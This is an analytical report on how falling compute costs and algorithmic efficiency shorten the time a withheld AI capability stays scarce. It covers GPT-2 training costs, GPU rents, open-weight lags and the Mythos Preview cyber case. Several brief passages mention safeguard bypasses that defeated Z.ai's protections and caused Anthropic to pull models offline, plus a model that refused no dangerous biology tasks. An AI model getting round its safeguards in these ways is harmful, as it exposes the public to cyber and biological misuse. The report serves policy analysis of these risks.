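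Private review still depends on the company's cooperation, and the company can decide which evidence the public sees. SB 53 limits this a little for the documents it requires. A developer may remove trade secrets or information that would endanger public safety, but must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. If legislators kept the evidence confidential, they could examine it without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

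## Whether falling costs remove the barrier

Other people can find cheaper ways to train a model with the same abilities, even if a company keeps its weights and methods secret for years. Pilz and colleagues give two early examples. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, by a lower estimate than Cottier's. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

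Neither saving required repeating the original training run. A copier who wants an ability can use whatever method is cheapest at the time.

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given result, which researchers call a rise in algorithmic efficiency. Faster chips perform more operations per hour. But the price of renting those chips depends on supply and demand, so it can rise even as algorithms and chips improve.

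### GPT-2 from $43,000 to $48

GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019, has an unusually good record of training costs because Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has trained models of its quality several times. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy calculated that the original run used 32 Google TPU v3 units for a week. His own runs used one server with eight H100s.

| Date | Hardware | Time | Rent per unit per hour | Cost |
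|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 hours | $8.00 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $3.50 | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $3.00 | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $3.00 | $48 |

The January run cost about 600 times less than the original, which means the cost fell 2.5-fold every year for seven years. The March figure comes from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a free program for training small language models, which he has kept updating. That figure could be as low as $15 on spare capacity, which cloud companies rent out cheaply because they can take it back at any time.

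Better chips explain only a small part of the 600-fold fall. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), the computing speed that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two and a half years, while Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling time of about two years. Over seven years, those rates make computing 7 to 11 times cheaper. Software and data must account for the remaining 50- to 90-fold saving, or a little under twofold a year. This split is rough because the trends cover chips in general, not the particular machines in the table.

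The 2024 and 2026 runs are easier to compare because they used the same type of chip. Training time fell nearly eightfold in 18 months, from 24 hours to about three, and none of the drop came from new hardware. Some of it came from a change of goal. The 2024 run trained a model of GPT-2's full size, whereas *nanochat* can use any size that beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests.

The changes since January show how much the training text can matter. Using 8-bit arithmetic and a slightly different model size cut the time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. Processing more text in each training step cut it to 2.76. Then a contributor replaced the training text with ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA, and the time dropped to 2.02 hours. The new dataset saved more time than the other changes combined, but the $48 doesn't include NVIDIA's work in preparing it.

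GPT-2 may be an unusually favorable example of falling costs. The people improving *nanochat* know exactly which score they have to beat, and they can test an idea on a smaller model in about five minutes. Nobody can try hundreds of ideas that way on a $190 million training run. The $48 cost also excludes the experiments that led to the current recipe, although a copier doesn't have to repeat them because the recipe is public.

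### Rents rose in 2026

The price of a one-year contract for an NVIDIA H100 GPU rose 38 percent in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, and until late 2025 most people in the GPU rental business expected it to get steadily cheaper as the next generation, Blackwell, became available. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

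SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributes the increase mainly to demand. Image and video generators and coding agents such as Claude Code use far more computing than a chatbot conversation. Memory chips also became much more expensive, which pushed up server prices and led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. The firm sells price data and helps AI companies find GPUs, so it has an interest in the market, but its index draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

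Rents seem to have stayed high. The index of completed H100 rentals reported by EconoTimes was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, up 4.6 percent from a month earlier. This index covers different contracts from the SemiAnalysis index, so we can't tell from them exactly how much rents rose between March and October.

The GPU shortage affects expensive models more than cheap ones. Training a GPT-2-level model takes only two hours on one server. But when SemiAnalysis asked providers about renting 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half had none left. The biggest clusters mostly went to AI laboratories on four- or five-year contracts.

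Better algorithms may raise the cost of renting chips. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that we should expect compute prices to rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows. If an hour on an H100 produces a more useful model than it did a year ago, companies will pay more for that hour. Part of what a copier saves through better algorithms then goes to the owner of the chips.

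### How fast algorithms improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the main recent sources of estimates of algorithmic efficiency, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year. Most tests of AI models become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The paper uses statistics to put many tests and models on a single scale, so that it can compare two models even if they never took the same test.

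Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews other published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their error margins are included. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but he admits that this guess might easily have been different.

The estimates vary partly because companies often hide how much compute their models took, so researchers must fill the gaps with doubtful assumptions. In an earlier paper, the Epoch AI author assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

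Simple comparisons between models give a more modest estimate. OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI estimates from this and similar comparisons that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three other estimates, all of roughly three- or fourfold a year.

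A copier cares most about how quickly the compute needed to match existing models falls, and this may be faster than older estimates suggest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how quickly the compute fell. It estimated a 16- to 60-fold drop each year, compared with threefold in an older study that covered only pretraining.

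There are good reasons to doubt the high end of that range:

- The results for different capability levels ran from barely above 1 to more than 19,000, so the average depends heavily on how one combines them. The analyst's own overall guess was 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200.
- Some of the early models were inefficient, which makes later ones look better. Dropping two suspects, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the average from almost 60 to 44, although the median stayed at 16.
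- Newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind.
- Reasoning models need less training to reach a given score, but they cost more to use.

The estimate for followers also includes models trained on a stronger model's outputs, so the 16- to 60-fold rate already reflects the saving from distillation. Subtracting a further saving for distillation would count it twice. If laboratories blocked distillation, followers would presumably improve more slowly than they did in those years.

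### Better data and larger scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year seems too fast to come from better algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. Yet Epoch AI points out that the two models have broadly similar designs. The review offers two explanations, which would affect someone trying to copy a result differently.

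Much of the improvement in training efficiency comes from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. The switch to ClimbMix had a similar but smaller effect. Improvements in data may spread more slowly than improvements in method, because a competitor can use a method once it has been described, but needs the dataset itself, or the money to build a similar one, to benefit from better data. If the owner publishes the dataset, as NVIDIA did with ClimbMix, everyone can get the saving at once.

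The other explanation is that some improvements matter more in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network for language. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, the saving would be more than 20,000-fold.

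Most of the saving came from only two changes. Researchers replaced LSTMs with Transformers, and after DeepMind's work on scaling laws they trained smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose by only 2.23-fold a year for a training run of 10²³ FLOP. Some of the faster estimates may therefore reflect developers using the same few ideas in ever larger runs rather than finding many new ones.

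If this is right, the barrier to copying expensive models may fall faster than the barrier for cheap ones, since a large run gains more from the same idea. That would weaken the case for concentrating restraint on expensive models. It would also mean a group with very little compute gains less from published ideas than the headline rates would imply.

But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for GPT-3's scale is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the February essay, objects that the study tested six innovations while the field has produced more than 40. The study left out several that DeepSeek used to make V3 cheap to train, such as its method of using only a small part of the network for each token.

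### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Most outside estimates rest on guesses about how much compute the leading companies use. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that, in Anthropic's view, algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. This fits his disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than outsiders had generally assumed. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

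An outsider would probably need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model as good as Claude, because Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret. The disclosure therefore doesn't mean that anyone with $190 million could do it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he has no access to their figures. His comments appear in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

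McCandlish also said Anthropic had recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. The lower threshold would cover more models, but only for a while, because if efficiency rises sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. He argued that regulators should consider a model's abilities as well as its training compute.

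*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining. The measurements cover 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure to agree on limits to how fast they advance. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the measurements.

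The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

The sudden change may have come from OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, fixing the problem in early 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at about the same time, and the curve should become less steep once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes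 that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture many gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz interprets the whole loss curve the same way, since it hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, even though the models got much better.

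The OpenAI data show that a leading company is advancing quickly. They are weak evidence of how fast copying is getting cheaper, because a fall in loss can come from either a bigger training run or a better method. Someone copying the result can use the better method if it leaks, but has to pay for the bigger run.

### The net effect on cost

The rent and efficiency figures together give a rough estimate of how fast the dollar cost of copying falls. If rents rise by 35 percent in a year while efficiency improves sixfold, the copier needs a sixth of the chip-hours but pays 1.35 times as much for each. The cost therefore falls by a factor of 6 ÷ 1.35, or about 4.4. The table applies the same calculation to a model that costs $50 million to train today.

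| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain in a year | Net fall in cost | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.23-fold | 1.7-fold | $30 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.4-fold | $11 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 7.4-fold | $7 million |
| MIRI, low end for followers | 16-fold | 12-fold | $4 million |

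Rents would have to rise sixfold in a year to cancel a sixfold gain in efficiency, and they have not risen nearly that much. Even at the slowest estimated rate of efficiency gains, rents would have to more than double every year. The 2026 shortage has therefore probably slowed the fall in the cost of copying without reversing it.

The uncertainty about efficiency matters much more than the rise in rents. If these rates continued, a group with $1 million could afford the $50 million model in nearly eight years on the slowest estimate and in under two years on the fastest. A developer who withholds weights to delay copying can't currently tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

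The calculation also covers only compute, so the total cost of copying a model that needs a lot of expert-written data will fall more slowly than the costs in the table.

### A leader and a follower

Falling costs help both the company that trained the original model and the people copying it. A simple example shows how Pilz and colleagues' access effect and performance effect work together.

Suppose a leading developer spends $200 million on its best training run every year, a smaller follower spends $5 million, and costs fall 4.4-fold a year for both. The table shows what each developer's model would have cost to train in year 0. In this example, a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, appears in models with a year-0 cost of $300 million or more.

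| Year | Leader's model | Follower's model | Who has the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $5 million | Nobody |
| 1 | $880 million | $22 million | The leader |
| 2 | $3.9 billion | $97 million | The leader |
| 3 | $17 billion | $430 million | Both |

The leader stays 40 times ahead throughout, which at this rate is a lead of about two and a half years. The follower still acquires the dangerous ability in the third year.

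Real leaders also raise their spending. You found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the leader in the example tripled the budget for its best run every year, it would be more than 1,000 times ahead by year 3. The follower would still reach the dangerous ability on the same date, because the date depends only on the follower's own budget and how fast its costs fall.

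Secrecy about methods can delay that date. Pilz and colleagues note that efficiency gains don't reach everyone equally, since leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods and some design their own chips. If the follower's efficiency improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, with the same rise in rents, the follower would need about five years instead of just under three to reach the dangerous ability. Withholding methods could protect the public from smaller developers as well as rich rivals, provided the methods don't leak and the smaller developers don't discover them independently.

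### When a lead helps defenders

The leader's advantage protects other people if a better model can undo the harm that a weaker one does. Software security is the most hopeful case, because the leader can have flaws repaired before the follower's model is good enough to find them, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. If the follower's model eventually became as good, the leader could still check more code by running many more copies of its own. But the lead helps only if the repairs reach the people who use the software.

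A lead helps less when attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. A cure must also be tested and manufactured, and a better model can't speed up either step much. In such cases, the risk depends on when the follower's model becomes dangerous, however far ahead the leader is by then. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for such abilities early and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

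The leader can also lose its advantage by running out of room to improve. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has improved them little since. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The leader stops improving near the ceiling, and falling costs let everyone else catch up. Face-swapping may be close to its ceiling, because once a fake is good enough to fool most people, a better generator adds little to the harm.

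An agreement to slow down would have a similar effect if it bound only the leaders. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at agreed levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. If the leader in the example stopped at its year-1 level, the follower would reach that level about two and a half years later, as long as costs kept falling. The pause would give the leader time to make its models safer and help others prepare, but it would lose part of its lead over less careful developers.

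## How long a withheld capability stays scarce

The follower in that example stayed two and a half years behind because it spent a fortieth as much as the leader. Real followers are closer behind. Since 2024, leading open-weight models have usually come out two to six months after an equally good closed model, one that people can use only through its developer's service.

The private lag is the time from the first model with a capability until a rival developer has a model with the same capability. The public lag runs from the same starting point until anyone can download the weights of such a model. For GPT-3, the private lag was seven months and the public lag was 23 months. In the months between, the rival could still choose who used its model and cut off anyone who misused it.

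Private lags are hard to measure because developers rarely announce models they don't sell. Most published figures are estimates of the public lag, usually measured from the date a closed model goes on sale, which may be months after its developer finished it.

### Measuring the public lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 had matched its score.

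Raschka also gives figures for 3 December of about three months for Kimi and six for Ergo. These measure how old the abilities of the best free models are, so they grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better free model. Kimi's grew from 64 to 93 days. The figure on the day of release better measures how long a capability stayed scarce.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By this measure, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October. But Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, when the lag was about five months.

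The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares release dates to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. According to AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has since "broadly held".

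The table puts these results on the same clock, counting to the day the weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Skills tested | Closed model it matched | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General (Raschka) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| Amazon Ergo | General (Raschka) | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | about 5 months |
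| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

The lag depends on the skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability but five months behind in attacking networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates an average lag of four months in general ability for early 2026, and a lag of about seven months in judging from photographs how to assemble furniture.

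The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train on material that resembles a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so lags measured on public tests are probably too short.

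A model with high benchmark scores can also be unreliable. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen complicated attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but in separate tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success, but needs a model that usually works if failures set off an alarm. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders to raise an alarm.

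Raschka acknowledges that unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one. His count for Ergo starts with Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, in early April. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, Ergo's lag was nearly eight months.

These figures don't show the lag growing as frontier models become more expensive. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The cost of the largest training runs has risen several-fold since Llama 3.1 came out, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

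### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good test of how long a withheld capability stays scarce, because Anthropic withheld public access to the model as well as its weights. On 7 April 2026 it gave access to the members of Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. Just Security reports that the programme included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

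Outsiders disagreed about how soon a rival would catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and some tests showed little difference between it and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers two explanations for the similar results. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the strongest models. On harder tests, the version that Glasswing members received was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had outscored Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's private lag was therefore between a few weeks and about six months.

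The public lag depends on what counts as a match. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like models from November and February, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. SecureWorld's *Alert* was therefore premature when it announced in June that GLM-5.2 had already matched Mythos at finding bugs. Uren (2026) was also premature in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that nobody could confine such abilities to well-meaning users any longer.

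GLM-5.3 came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. AISI's December result, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, is stronger evidence. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Mythos Preview's abilities therefore stayed out of public reach for just under five months if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, and seven months if only Kimi does.

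### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Using public records, Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that the best models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

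The members' results may not be due entirely to the model, because they also had far more money to spend on looking for flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched its code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

A discovered software flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack a popular browser from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Finding flaws faster can therefore give attackers new openings unless updates also reach users faster.

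The head start also reached relatively few organisations. Glasswing began with about 50 members, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. But defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software before GLM-5.3 arrived, so its first weeks can't show what would have happened without those repairs.

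Some people called the wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that followed "Black October", and the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were reportedly overstretched. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because they could surge either when defenders find and announce more flaws or when attackers exploit more of them.

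### A rival's decision to publish

The public lag lasts until a company publishes the weights of a comparable model, however many companies hold one privately. OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks but also kept its weights private, so the capability didn't become available to everyone until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

Companies behind the frontier often have good reasons to publish their models' weights. Amazon had sold its own closed models for years with middling results, and competition from open models pushed it to release Ergo's weights, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026). Moonshot didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand for Kimi K3 and stopped accepting subscribers three days after unveiling it, Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the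 model on their own machines and spread it for Moonshot. A company that leads the field gives up more by publishing, since customers will pay for a model they can't get elsewhere.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, according to Baptista and Chen. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The delay lengthened Mythos Preview's public lag by roughly a tenth. The safeguards added little to it, since simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

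A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours after the US government objected to a way to bypass their safeguards. About two weeks later, the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted organisations. Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.3 after August, because other people already had copies.

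Once the weights are public, the cost of training no longer limits who can use the model. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. The largest open-weight models need many chips, but users can rent the chips or wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

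Training cost still affects how soon a company willing to publish can build a comparable model, but so do the company's budget and experience. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, and the first open equivalent took 23 months. A model like Mythos Preview probably cost more than ten times as much to train, yet an open-weight model came close in five months. Nobody was routinely training and publishing models of that size in 2020, but several well-funded companies were by 2026, and some had used Claude's answers to help them catch up.

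### What a few months are worth

Suppose criminals with access to a model would cause $100 million of damage a month. Keeping it from them for five months avoids $500 million of damage, even if nobody prepares. If defenders use the time to make later attacks half as harmful, they avoid another $50 million every month after the model becomes public. Ten months after the release, the preparation has prevented as much damage as the delay did.

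A short delay helps most with software flaws, because a repair can protect people permanently. A company that runs its own online service can install a repair the same day, but a hospital may have to replace a scanner or wait for the manufacturer to update it, and five months may be too short for either.

For fake sexual images and cloned voices, most of the benefit of withholding a model is the harm avoided during the delay, because no update protects a person's likeness. A five-month delay is still worthwhile if withholding the model has few downsides, though it doesn't prevent later harm.

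Biological weapons could do much more harm, and defences against them take longer to build. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks SaferAI set it. Governments could extend DNA order screening in a few months if they had the rules ready, but developing vaccines and building the capacity to make them usually takes years. Preparation for hazards like this therefore has to begin before the first closed model has the dangerous ability.
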